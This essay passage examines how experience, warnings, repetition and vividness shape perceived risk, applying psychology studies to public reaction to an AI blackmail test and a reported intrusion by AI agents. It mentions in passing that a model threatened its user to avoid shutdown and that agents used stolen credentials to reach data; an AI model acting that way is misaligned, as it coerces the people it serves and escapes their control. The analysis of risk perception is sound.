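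He points to similar behavior outside the laboratory. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, house sales suggested that new buyers lowered their estimates of the risk as information spread about where and how often earthquakes occur. But the buyers may have had other reasons for paying more, so the experiment is clearer evidence.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments that used these villages, with 841 participants in all. The odds stayed on the screen throughout. In half of the game, the dangerous villages yielded 25% less on average than the safe one, yet participants chose them 48% of the time. Of the 681 people who lost points to a disaster at least once, 70% moved house on the next turn, but many moved only within the same village. Disaster struck 261 people three or more times, so any of them who fled to the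 safe village after their first disaster must have gone back to a dangerous one. Seeing a disaster hit a different village had no detectable effect on whether people moved.

A simpler experiment helps explain why extra reports can encourage risk-taking. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) had 89 students pick cells on a grid for 200 rounds. In the safe area, almost every pick cost two pennies. In the risky area, a pick usually cost one penny but had a 1-in-200 chance of costing 200 pennies. The average loss was about the same in both areas, and the odds were always visible.

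Every second round, some students also got a summary of what all 130 cells in each area would have cost. They picked the risky area 34% more often than students who saw only their own results. A report on just one randomly chosen cell in each area raised risky picks by 39%. When the risky area instead produced a larger loss about half the time, the reports made little difference.

This happened even though about 48% of the full summaries (1 − 0.995¹³⁰) listed at least one loss of 200 pennies, if the cells' results were independent. Students may have become slightly more cautious right after seeing such a loss, but a typical summary listed far more cells where the risky choice had turned out better.

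News about AI misbehavior usually leaves out those uneventful cases. An article about the blackmail test describes the threat but not the millions of ordinary conversations that took place the same day. The grid and village experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people react to a single alarming story. They are more relevant to how people react when a company regularly publishes how many of its AI agents' tasks ended in harm and how many did not. Such a count, even if honest, could make people more willing to use the agents.

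### Warnings that backfire

A warning can also backfire by drawing attention to a behavior people would not otherwise have considered. *Warning* (2026), in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, presents a model in which warnings backfire at first if few people would have thought of the behavior on their own. The model also predicts that people who try the behavior will do it more often as they gain experience, if it is usually rewarding and seldom leads to a loss. An experiment on risky clicks supported both predictions, and two more extended them to danger zones and misinformation.

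Someone who has never thought of letting an AI agent run a mailbox may learn from the blackmail story that such agents exist. If that person tries one and it saves time for a few weeks, the warning could increase the use of such agents. This is only a possibility, since none of the experiments involved AI agents, and it is less plausible for people who already have access to an agent at work.

Time may weaken a warning in a different way. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning. Among smokers who expected delivery within a day, those who saw the warning ordered an average of 0.75 packs, compared with 3.00 for those who did not. When delivery was three months away, those who saw the warning ordered more, averaging 5.16 packs compared with 0.87.

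A second study varied the time since people had seen an advertisement for artificial sweetener. Women who could buy it at once ordered less if they had seen a warning. After two weeks, women who had seen the warning ordered an average of 2.92 packages, compared with 0.80 for women who had not seen it. Steinhart and colleagues argue that the side effects fade from people's minds while the warning makes the advertisement seem more trustworthy. They also asked 100 other women what they remembered of the advertisement. General recollections, such as having seen a warning, were much more common after days than after minutes.

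These studies were small, with fewer than 20 people per group on average. Orders also varied widely among the smokers who ordered the most packs. Their average was 5.16 packs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.38, so a few very large orders could have produced much of the effect.

The explanation also depends on the warning being part of a message that promotes the product. Anthropic's original account of the blackmail scenario comes close, because the company published it in a document released with the model it was selling. A customer who read it might later remember little except that Anthropic had been open about its model's faults. The explanation doesn't cover people who read about the test in a newspaper, because they saw no advertisement that they could come to trust.

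### What 2,000 safe sessions can show

If each chatbot session has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly, a person has about an 82% chance of completing 2,000 sessions without a bad one (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰).

Laplace's rule of succession, the formula behind the earlier estimate for a year of safe days, also applies here. It starts by treating every possible rate of failure, from never to always, as equally likely. After *n* safe sessions, a failure rate of *q* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *q*)ⁿ, because that is the chance of *n* safe sessions in a row at that rate. The average failure rate under these weights is

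1/(*n* + 2)

For 2,000 sessions, this is 1 in 2,002, or about five times the true rate. The same reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* sessions will all be safe. For another 2,000 sessions, that is 2,001/4,001, or about 50%, although the true chance is 82%. A person who followed Laplace's rule would be too worried in this example. People with long safe records tend to make the opposite mistake and act as if the risk were smaller than it is.

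The rule's starting point is hard to defend, since few people would think a chatbot as likely to fail in half of all sessions as in one in 10,000. A comparison that does not depend on it is to ask how often a clean record would occur at different rates of failure:

| True rate of bad sessions | Chance of 2,000 safe sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
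| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |

A heavy user with a clean record therefore has very good reason to doubt that one session in 100 goes badly. But the record is almost no help in telling whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. That tenfold difference hardly matters if the harm is a minor annoyance, but if it is blackmail or the loss of a company's data, the difference could decide whether the tool is worth using.

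All of this assumes 2,000 comparable sessions. If ordinary conversations provide no evidence about an agent running a mailbox, *n* is zero for the new task and Laplace's rule gives a 1-in-2 chance of failure. That forecast is absurd, but it shows that the rule is of little use without relevant experience.

### Heavy users, new users and non-users

Most heavy users will probably change their behavior less than other readers after reading about the blackmail test. They have both a habit and a long record of safe use, and Barron and colleagues found that students in that position kept taking a risk even after learning its exact odds. Heavy users also have a good reason to discount the story, because it is about an agent in an invented company, whereas the students were warned about the button they were pressing.

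But heavy users are also the people most likely to have had a bad session. In the example above, 18% of people with 2,000 sessions would have had one, compared with about 0.5% of people with 50. An average for all heavy users could hide a calm majority and a minority with a very different view.

New users should respond more to a warning, especially if it comes as they decide what the AI system may do. A message that appears when someone first connects an agent to a mailbox should therefore work better than a news story months before or after. It could also work on someone who has used chatbots for years, because the decision about the mailbox is new to them. But trust built up through chatting may carry over to the agent, and the button experiments did not test whether safe experience with one task affects how people respond to a warning about another.

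People who have never used an AI system have only the description, so they should be the most cautious at first. That caution may fade before they have a decision to make. Someone might read about the blackmail test, spend a year watching colleagues use agents without trouble, and then get an agent of her own. Her experience would be much like that of the early-warned group in Study 4, who took the risk about three-quarters of the time.

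Surveys that compare heavy users with non-users cannot easily test these predictions. Barron and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Halpern-Felsher and others in which people who had drunk alcohol estimated a lower chance of a car accident after drinking than people who had never drunk it. Safe experience may have reassured the drinkers, or people who saw little danger may have been more willing to drink. The same doubt would apply to a survey in which heavy chatbot users worried less about AI than non-users. A stronger test would show the warning to a random half of new users as they set up an agent and to the other half a few months later, then compare what the two groups let their agents do.

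## Harm people have lived through, and simulated experience of it

The gambling experiments did not rule out the narrower claim that people who have suffered a harm give it more weight than people who have only read about it. Studies of floods, car crashes and stock-market falls support this claim better than those experiments do. Hertwig and Wulff cite a review of natural hazards that calls personal experience "a strong factor in risk perception". But people's reactions to these events usually fade, and in several of the studies many of the people who reacted had not been hurt.

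### How one bad outcome can last

The hot-stove effect, mentioned earlier as a reason people avoid risky buttons, can turn a single bad outcome into a lasting aversion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, trace it to the habit of repeating what has worked and dropping what has not. Suppose two people try the same AI agent, which on average is neither better nor worse than doing the work by hand. One has a lucky first week and keeps using it, and her later results gradually correct her impression. The other has a bad first week and stops, so he gets no further results that could correct his.

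*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which an option's true average payoff is zero. Each learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below it. A learner whose first two draws average +1 can expect a final average of 2/12, or about 0.17, while a learner whose first two average −1 can expect −2/3, because one new draw dilutes the early result much less than ten do.

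If the payoffs follow a normal distribution, the average final estimate across all learners is

−σ√*k*(*h* − *l*) / [√(2π)(*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)]

where *k* is the number of first draws, *h* and *l* are the numbers of later draws after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With σ = 1, this gives −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up thinking the option is worse than it is. If disappointed learners stopped altogether (*l* = 0), the average would be −0.24. The error grows in proportion to σ, so it is largest for options with very variable results.

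The pessimism in this example doesn't come from fear or bad arithmetic. Most learners would end up too pessimistic even if they updated their beliefs perfectly, although a minority with high estimates would then balance them out. Denrell and March add that slow learning or poor memory weakens the effect, because people give the option another chance. However, they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

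Researchers disagree about how strong the hot-stove effect is. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) reports an experiment in which 42 students in Kyoto chose 400 times between 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4 points. Relying on a few recent draws should favor the gamble, which usually pays more, while the hot-stove effect should favor the sure 3 points. The students gambled 48% of the time, though three of them gambled only once and one gambled every time. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, who had concluded that the hot-stove effect was weak, students gambled 63% of the time. The two experiments used different groups of students, so something other than the hot-stove effect may explain the lower figure in Kyoto.

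The effect also depends on whether people can stop using the agent. An employee who has to keep using an agent after it deletes a folder will probably see it work properly the next day. Someone who uses one at home can cancel the subscription, so their distrust should last longer.

The hot-stove effect may also preserve a fear that began with a description rather than an injury. A person who reads about the blackmail test and decides never to try an agent gets no good results to set against the story. This is an inference, because the experiments all began with outcomes rather than news reports.

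### Floods, and floods on television

Flood insurance allows an unusually direct comparison between people whose communities were hit by a disaster and people who only saw it on the news. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracks the number of flood insurance policies in American communities before and after large regional floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and the federal government sets the price, which it does not raise in response to a home flooding. Flood maps and decades of records are public, so homeowners learn very little from a new flood that they could not have looked up.

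The number of policies per person nonetheless jumped in the year after a flood and then declined. In Gallagher's 2013 manuscript, the increase peaks at 9% and is no longer detectable after nine years. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded area, the increase was one-third as large and lasted six years. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. Homeowners also reacted just as much when the flooded town had a very different flood history from their own, which suggests that they were not considering how informative the flood was about their own risk.

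Living through harm thus had a larger and longer-lasting effect than news of it, though the news also had an effect. The comparison may understate the difference, because many houses in a flooded community stayed dry.

A 9% increase is also modest in absolute terms. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. If one-third of the owners in a community had policies, a 9% increase would add only three percentage points, and most of the uninsured would still have no policy the year after a flood.

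Some of the later decline may come from people moving away. The number of policies returned to its old level faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which is what we would expect if newcomers paid little attention to floods that happened before they arrived. But Gallagher had only policy counts by community, so he could not tell whether a policy lapsed because its holder had forgotten the flood or had moved away.

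A much longer record also points to turnover. In a study that Hertwig and Wulff describe, Fanta and colleagues (2019) examined 1,300 settlements' experience of major floods. They found that "respect for floods waned in the second generation", when people moved from safer sites back toward the river. Many of those people would have known the flood only from their elders' stories. This fits the idea that a description affects people less than the event itself, although they could also have returned for the advantages of living near a river.

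### Crashes and market falls

The caution of the young drivers mentioned earlier began to fade much sooner, in the third month after a severe crash, though they still took fewer risks than before it. Drivers who had not crashed also became more careful over time, so experience may explain some of the caution that remained.

Hertwig and Wulff suggest that safe trips gradually reduce the fear. That could explain why drivers recovered in months while flooded communities took years. Few people can give up driving for good after one crash, and someone who drives every day soon has dozens of uneventful trips, whereas flood insurance comes up for renewal only once a year.

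Stock-market falls seem to have the longest effect. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested the popular belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided financial risk for the rest of their lives. They used surveys of American households from the 1960s to 2007 to compare people of different ages in the same year. In the 1960s, older people had lived through the Depression, while younger people had experienced mostly good markets. By the early 1980s, younger people had experienced mostly bad markets.

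In each period, people who had lived through lower stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put less of their money into them. The published version of *Depression Babies* adds that people who had lived through lower returns were more pessimistic about future returns. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, wealth, income and the year of the survey. Living through poor bond returns made people less likely to own bonds, but not less likely to own stocks.

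Malmendier and Nagel used their results to project the effects of 2008, when American stocks lost about 36% after inflation. They estimated that the crash would lower stock ownership by about six percentage points among 30-year-olds and about three points among 60-year-olds. Only about 20% of 30-year-olds had owned stocks in 2007. For a 30-year-old, the 2008 return made up 6.7% of the lifetime average that best predicted behavior, twice the weight it would have if every year of life counted equally. As that person ages, the projected weight falls to 3.8% at 40 and 1.7% at 60, which is about what equal weighting would give.

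In this research, however, "experience" means the market's returns during a person's lifetime. A 30-year-old who had never owned a share counts as having experienced the crash of 2008, whether they lost a job, watched a parent's savings shrink or only followed the news. The study shows that living through a bad period matters, but it can't show whether people who lost money reacted more than people who watched others lose it. If AI systems caused a series of well-publicized disasters, people who were adults at the time might stay warier than those who came later, even if few of them had been harmed.

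### More concern, but not more policy

A disaster can also raise concern without producing a policy to prevent the next one. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) reviews research on this in climate politics. Floods strengthened belief in climate change in Germany and raised perceptions of its risks in England and Wales. In Europe more widely, people exposed to extreme weather were more likely to vote for Green parties. But Rowan (2022) found no significant relationship between climate disasters and policies to limit climate change. Local governments that acted after extreme weather usually prepared for the next event rather than cutting emissions.

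Galanis and colleagues propose that a disaster makes voters want prevention but also uses up the money and attention that prevention needs. Their example is 1990, when an unusual number of storms hit Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries did. They present the comparison only as an illustration, and with just 16 countries it is weak evidence.

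A company recovering from an attack by AI agents could face the same conflict. Its staff may be more worried about AI than ever but still spend the next month replacing passwords and rebuilding servers.

### One large disaster or many small ones

The village experiments, which Liang and colleagues combined, tested whether the scale of a disaster matters when each person's risk stays the same. The rarer disasters hit 90 of a village's 100 houses, and the more frequent ones hit 9. Either way, a participant's house had a 0.9% chance of damage in each round, and the participant lost the same number of points if it was damaged.

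The table shows what participants did in the round after their first loss.

| Next choice | After a large disaster (404 people) | After a small disaster (277 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the safe village | 31% | 21% |
| Moved to the other dangerous village | 21% | 7% |
| Stayed in the same village | 48% | 72% |

Large disasters led 52% of people to leave their village, compared with 28% for small ones. People who stayed after a large disaster also hesitated longer, taking about ten seconds more than in the previous round, compared with six seconds more for those who stayed after a small disaster. Yet many of the people who left were no safer. After a large disaster, about one in five paid a small fee to move to the other dangerous village, where the risk to their house was the same.

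Participants chose where to live, so the two groups may have differed before the disaster. But most had tried more than one village by then, so the difference is less likely to have come only from the kind of person who lived in each.

Direct harm had a much stronger effect than a disaster that hit only the neighbors. But the people who lost points most often had also taken the most risks throughout the game. This would complicate any survey that compared people harmed by an AI with everyone else, because those who give agents the most access are probably more likely to be harmed and might still be bolder than average afterwards.

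If the pattern carries over to AI, a single failure that exposed 1,000 customers' files on one day would drive away more of them than 1,000 separate failures spread over a year. The experiments used small losses of points and computer-drawn houses, so they are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

### Putting the audience inside the simulation

The blackmail test put the AI in a simulation, and the public only read about it later. In studies of simulated experience, people take part in the simulation themselves, either by drawing outcomes or by facing an artificial version of the danger.

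Hertwig and Wulff describe a tool that Kaufmann and colleagues built for investors. Students at a German university divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a figure for the expected return. Others used the tool to draw possible returns one at a time from a distribution based on historical data, and watched a graph of the results build up. The students who used the tool put more money into the risky fund. They also had a more accurate idea of its expected return and the chance of losing money.

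Simulated experience made these students less cautious, and the change was apparently justified. Some of the benefit may have come from extra information, because the graph showed how widely the returns varied, which a single figure for the expected return does not show.

In a simpler exercise, Abel, Cole and Zia (2021) found that a few minutes of rolling dice could correct people's mistaken beliefs about their chances of winning the South African National Lottery. Winning is about as likely as rolling nine dice and getting nine sixes, which happens about once in 10 million attempts (6⁹ = 10,077,696). Someone who struggles to get even three sixes may understand "1 in 10 million" better than someone who only reads it.

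Both exercises depend on known odds. Nobody knows how often an AI agent in an ordinary office would threaten its user, so nobody can make accurate dice for it. Even with a known rate, almost nothing would happen in a realistic simulation of a rare harm. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a physician would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 children. If an agent did something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a participant would need to sit through about 6,900 tasks to have the same chance of seeing it. Most people would leave such an exercise with more experience of agents behaving safely than they had before. Summarizing thousands of tasks might not make them more cautious either, since students in the grid experiments took more risks when they saw summaries.

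Earthquake simulators get around this by producing an earthquake every time. Disaster training centers throughout Japan use them to show people how suddenly the shaking starts and let them practice responding. Hertwig and Wulff ask whether a simulator can convey this better than even the best description, but leave the question to future research. An office exercise in which an AI agent always acted against its user would work similarly. It could teach people what a threat looks like and whom to call, but it could also give them the impression that such threats are common, as a careless reader might conclude from the 96% figure in the blackmail test.

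Simulated danger can change what people do next. In a Dutch study that Liang and colleagues mention, people who experienced a flood in virtual reality spent more on flood insurance in later rounds of the simulation, though that is easier than paying a real premium every year.

The village experiments suggest that the effect of a simulated loss can be brief. Among people who suffered at least three disasters, 18% fled to the safe village after the first one but later returned to a dangerous village. This group excludes everyone who fled and stayed away, so the 18% figure can't be used to estimate how often the effect is brief.

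Role-play exercises involve the audience more directly than live AI demonstrations do. People who watch an agent threaten someone on a stage see harm happen to another person, and Hertwig and Wulff leave open how closely such secondhand experience resembles firsthand experience. In a role-play, a participant could spend an hour as the manager, hand the mailbox to an agent and then receive the threat.

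Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the blackmail test, watch it or play the manager in it. Everyone would then set up a real agent and decide which accounts it could open. The researchers would check those permissions again after six months of ordinary use to see whether an hour of playing the manager had any lasting effect.

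## The availability heuristic

People who use the availability heuristic judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily they can recall or imagine instances of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the heuristic in *Availability*. Someone who has never used an AI agent may judge how likely one is to threaten its user by how quickly an example comes to mind.

The shortcut often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. The blackmail test involves an affair and a threat, so it should come to mind easily and make AI seem more dangerous, even though it harmed nobody. But some of the best-known findings behind this prediction have not replicated well.

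### A list of famous names

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Each list had either 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, or 19 famous men, such as Richard Nixon, along with 20 less famous people of the other sex. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

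Another 86 people wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Someone judging by those averages would have thought that 59% of the names on the list were famous (12.3/20.7), when the true share was 49% (19/39). One group recalled the names and another judged the list, so the link between recall and judgment is an inference.

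The researchers' better-known test is less convincing. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose first for most of the letters, although all five are more common in third place. But only eight consonants are more common in third place, so a person who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of a word would have made the same mistake without searching their memory for examples.

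### Estimates and decision weights

Availability affects how probable an event seems, not the decision weight given to that probability. Suppose the blackmail story raises a manager's estimate that an agent will seriously harm her company from 1% to 5%. The availability heuristic could explain that change. If she then chooses according to the weighting formula given earlier, with γ at 0.6 and δ at 1, the weight she gives the harm rises from about 0.06 to about 0.15.

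A reliable published figure of 1% could correct her estimate, but the weight would still be about 0.06.

### Causes of death

The most famous evidence that news coverage distorts people's estimates is a 1978 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, *Judged frequency of lethal events*. They reported that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Even among causes that kill similar numbers of people, participants overestimated some and underestimated others. Of the 41 causes in the study, tornadoes, floods and homicide were among the most overestimated, while asthma, diabetes and stroke were among those underestimated. A local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although homicide killed 23% fewer people. The researchers suggested that such coverage might explain the errors.

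The size of the estimates is hard to interpret. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but one group's average estimate was 379 and another's was 88, according to *Rip of Lichtenstein et al 1978's table 5*, a transcription by the GitHub user richarddmorey. The researchers had given the first group the number of deaths from car accidents as a guide, and the second group the much smaller number from electrocution. Participants probably had no firm figure in mind and adjusted from the one they had just seen.

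The link to the news has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the American data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the Americans overestimated those causes relative to undramatic ones. The combined data were about seven times more probable if people did not make this error than if they did. Each group had only 45 to 85 participants, and the analysis compared how the causes ranked, so it could have missed smaller distortions.

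Deaths among people the participants knew predicted their estimates in all three countries, while news coverage predicted them only in the American data. Pachur concludes that people may discount examples that come from the media.

If people judge AI blackmail the same way, the story should have little effect on their estimates, because almost nobody knows a victim. However, everyone in these studies could draw on deaths in their own circle instead of the news, and most people have no comparable knowledge of AI agents with access to a mailbox. Pachur also notes that coverage may affect how concerned people are about a danger even if it doesn't change their estimate of how many people it kills.

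### Six examples or twelve

A person who easily recalls examples usually recalls many of them, so it is hard to tell whether the ease or the number affects their judgment. Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. People who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than people who described six (recounted in Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017, *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*). They had recalled more examples, but apparently took the difficulty of recalling them as a sign that they were not very assertive.

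The result reversed when participants heard distracting music as they worked. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), those who listed twelve examples rated themselves as more assertive. They could blame the music for the difficulty and judge themselves by the number of examples instead.

Weingarten and Hutchinson combined 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect, though they estimate that correcting for publication bias would reduce it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else also contributed.

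Large replications have been less encouraging. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project by Yeager and colleagues that repeated a set of psychology experiments with a nationally representative American sample. Only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed to reproduce its result with 661 people. In three other studies, they found no effect of ease on eyewitnesses' confidence. Participants found the harder task harder in three of the four studies, as intended, but this did not change their judgments.

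The original result is therefore doubtful, even if ease of recall matters for some other judgments. Its failure doesn't refute the availability heuristic as a whole, because people could still judge by which or how many examples they remember, without relying on a feeling of ease.

### Imagining an event

People can't look up the frequency of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such an event by trying to imagine how it could come about, and consider it likely if a plausible story comes to mind. They expected that many readers would have felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about one. They appealed to readers' own experience and did not measure the effect.

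Carroll (1978) tested the idea before the 1976 American presidential election. People who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), who ran the armed-robbery study mentioned earlier, also tried the method on householders who had been offered cable television. Those who imagined using the service were more likely to subscribe than those who only heard about its benefits. Hertwig and Wulff likewise note that imagining an event sometimes changed what people did.

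Explaining an event can have a similar effect. In a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a later event, such as suicide, might have happened. They then thought that event more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

The event also has to be easy to picture. Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Imagining it made the students think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

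These experiments are old, and later problems with research on ease of recall are a reason to run new ones. If their findings hold, the staged blackmail could raise people's estimates of AI risk more than the real attack on Hugging Face did, because far more office workers can picture a threatening email than an agent using stolen credentials to reach a dataset.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that once people have imagined one compelling scenario, they find it harder to think of others. A reader preoccupied with a story about an AI blackmailing someone might give little thought to an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong customer.

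### Listing what could go wrong

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, describes how the wording of a possibility affects its judged probability. When someone compares possibility *A* with its alternative *B*, the theory gives

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

where *s* is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a possibility seems to that person. If *A* consists of two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then

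*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

People usually give a general description a lower probability than the total they give its parts separately, because they don't think of all the parts for themselves. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, the probabilities people gave for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the probability they gave for death from "natural causes".

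Suppose a reader gives 1 unit of support to "an AI agent will seriously harm my company this year" and 9 units to the alternative. The judged probability of harm is 1/10, or 10%. The reader then sees an article that lists blackmail, leaked files and deleted records, and gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 units. Support for harm now totals 2 units, and its judged probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the article contained no new evidence about how often these harms occur.

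Detail can also increase support for the alternative. If another article listed all the tasks an agent might complete without trouble and doubled the support for "no serious harm" to 18, the original 10% would fall to about 5% (1/19). But detail does not always increase support. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples could lower the judged probability of the whole category. An article that illustrated AI risk with only far-fetched disasters might therefore reassure its readers.

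### News coverage and expected disasters

Climate surveys are a closer parallel to AI because they ask about future disasters rather than past deaths. In *The Expectations Channel of Climate Change*, Dietrich, Müller and Schoenle (2021) asked Americans how likely climate change was to cause a disaster within a year that would cost about 5% of GDP. The median answer was 12%. The researchers state that media coverage raised the probability people gave by up to 7 percentage points.

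That figure comes from comparing people with different news habits. Those who followed neither a major television station nor a major newspaper gave answers 6.9 points lower, after allowing for demographic differences. But people who already worry about disasters may also follow the news more closely. People living in a county with a past disaster gave answers up to 6.5 points higher, so local experience and news were associated with similar differences in expectations.

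The researchers also gave some respondents information before asking the question, which is a better test of cause and effect.

| What respondents read first | Change in stated probability |
|---|---|
| Part of a newspaper article on the 2020 hurricanes and wildfires | +0.9 to +1.8 points |
| A central banker's promise to help combat climate change | +1.4 to +2.9 points |
| A statement that none of 197 disasters in 20 years had cost 1% of GDP | −0.7 to −1.8 points |

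The ranges reflect different ways of analyzing the answers, and some of the smaller changes were not statistically significant. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 3.4 points for the newspaper article, but its detailed results do not go above 1.8. A single article had a much smaller effect than the 7-point comparison suggests. The statement by the central banker, Christine Lagarde, did not mention any disasters, yet it raised expectations at least as much as an article about real ones. Respondents may have reasoned that a central bank would act only on a serious danger, so easily recalled examples are not the only possible explanation.

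Among respondents who were good with probabilities, neither the article nor the promise had a detectable effect. The figures on past disasters lowered their answers by almost 3 points.

The survey also contains a possible example of support theory. Respondents gave the 5%-of-GDP disaster an average of 16% when they divided 100% among seven levels of damage, but 23% when asked about it directly in a question that named hurricanes, droughts, wildfires and flooding. Dietrich and colleagues regard the two answers as statistically indistinguishable, so the difference may be due to chance.

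### Repetition and availability cascades

Most people who know about the blackmail test have probably come across it more than once. Repetition can make a claim easier to remember, and Hertwig and Wulff cite evidence that it also makes people more confident in the claim, whether or not it is true. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which people thought an item had appeared more often when its repetitions were spread out. A story that returns every few months might therefore seem like several incidents, while a real attack that fills the news for one week might seem like one.

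In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how such repetition can reinforce itself. In an availability cascade, people talk about a danger, which makes it easier for others to recall and therefore more believable, so more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume so many others must know something. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", such as activists who publicize a danger in the hope of starting a cascade. They acknowledge that cascades can be beneficial, since some neglected dangers deserve attention.

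Repetition can mislead even careful people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that office agents are seriously unsafe, and that a colleague is twice as likely to warn about them if they are unsafe as if they are not. Five warnings based on five separate experiences would multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the probability to about 24%. If all five colleagues had read the same article about the blackmail test, their warnings would count as one, and the probability should rise to about 2%. A listener who doesn't ask where the warnings came from could easily make the larger adjustment.

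Repetition could therefore do more than realism to make an AI risk seem probable. This is an inference from separate lines of research, because none of these studies compared a test that people heard about often with a real incident that they heard about once.

### Remembering that it was only a test

One objection is that people remember the blackmail story as "only a test" and discount it. Pachur's results fit this idea, since people seemed to rely less on deaths they knew of from the media. But the imagining experiments count against it, because people who pictured themselves committing a robbery knew they hadn't committed one and still came to think it more likely.

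The label may also lose its influence over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles that supposedly came from either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people of the source after three weeks brought the difference back. People apparently still had some memory of the source but no longer connected it with the message unless reminded.

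This delayed gain in persuasion, known as the sleeper effect, does not always occur. In a meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found it more likely when people learned of a reason to doubt the message after reading it. An article headlined "AI blackmails executive" that mentions the simulation several paragraphs later fits that description better than one whose headline begins with "In a test".

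The delays in these experiments cannot show how long people will remember that the AI test was staged. An untrustworthy source is a reason to doubt that a claim is true, but the model in the test really did write the threatening email. People who forget that the test was staged might believe that a real executive was blackmailed, but even those who remember could reasonably worry about what the model would do in a real office.

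## Vivid information

Vividness can make a description forceful. A vivid message is concrete, emotional or rich in imagery, whatever its content. This weakens the third premise of the claim about staged tests, which is that a test without victims lacks what makes a description forceful. The blackmail test is arguably more vivid than the real attack on Hugging Face. The difference may have little effect, though, because experiments suggest that vividness makes a message only slightly more persuasive on average, and sometimes less.

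### What makes information vivid

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross described vivid information as likely to hold people's attention and excite their imagination. They attributed this to three qualities: it is "emotionally interesting", "concrete and imagery-provoking", and "proximate in a sensory, temporal ...", meaning close to the audience's senses, or near in time or place. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes this definition.

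| Quality | The blackmail test | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional interest | An affair, a threat and an imminent shutdown | A break-in by hundreds of agents, with little personal drama |
| Concrete and easy to picture | One manager and one threatening email | Stolen credentials, datasets and a message board |
| Near in time or place | An ordinary office, but an invented one | A real company, attacked in July 2026 |

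The blackmail story has the first two qualities. The model wrote the threat, so an article can quote it, and the approaching shutdown gives the plot a deadline. The story lacks nearness because the office was invented and there is no photograph of the manager or recording of his voice.

The definition is loose because it depends partly on the information's effect on attention. It also covers very different things. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways researchers had made messages vivid, including photographs, concrete words and personal stories, so a result for photographs may not apply to a story about an affair.

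### The same argument in two versions

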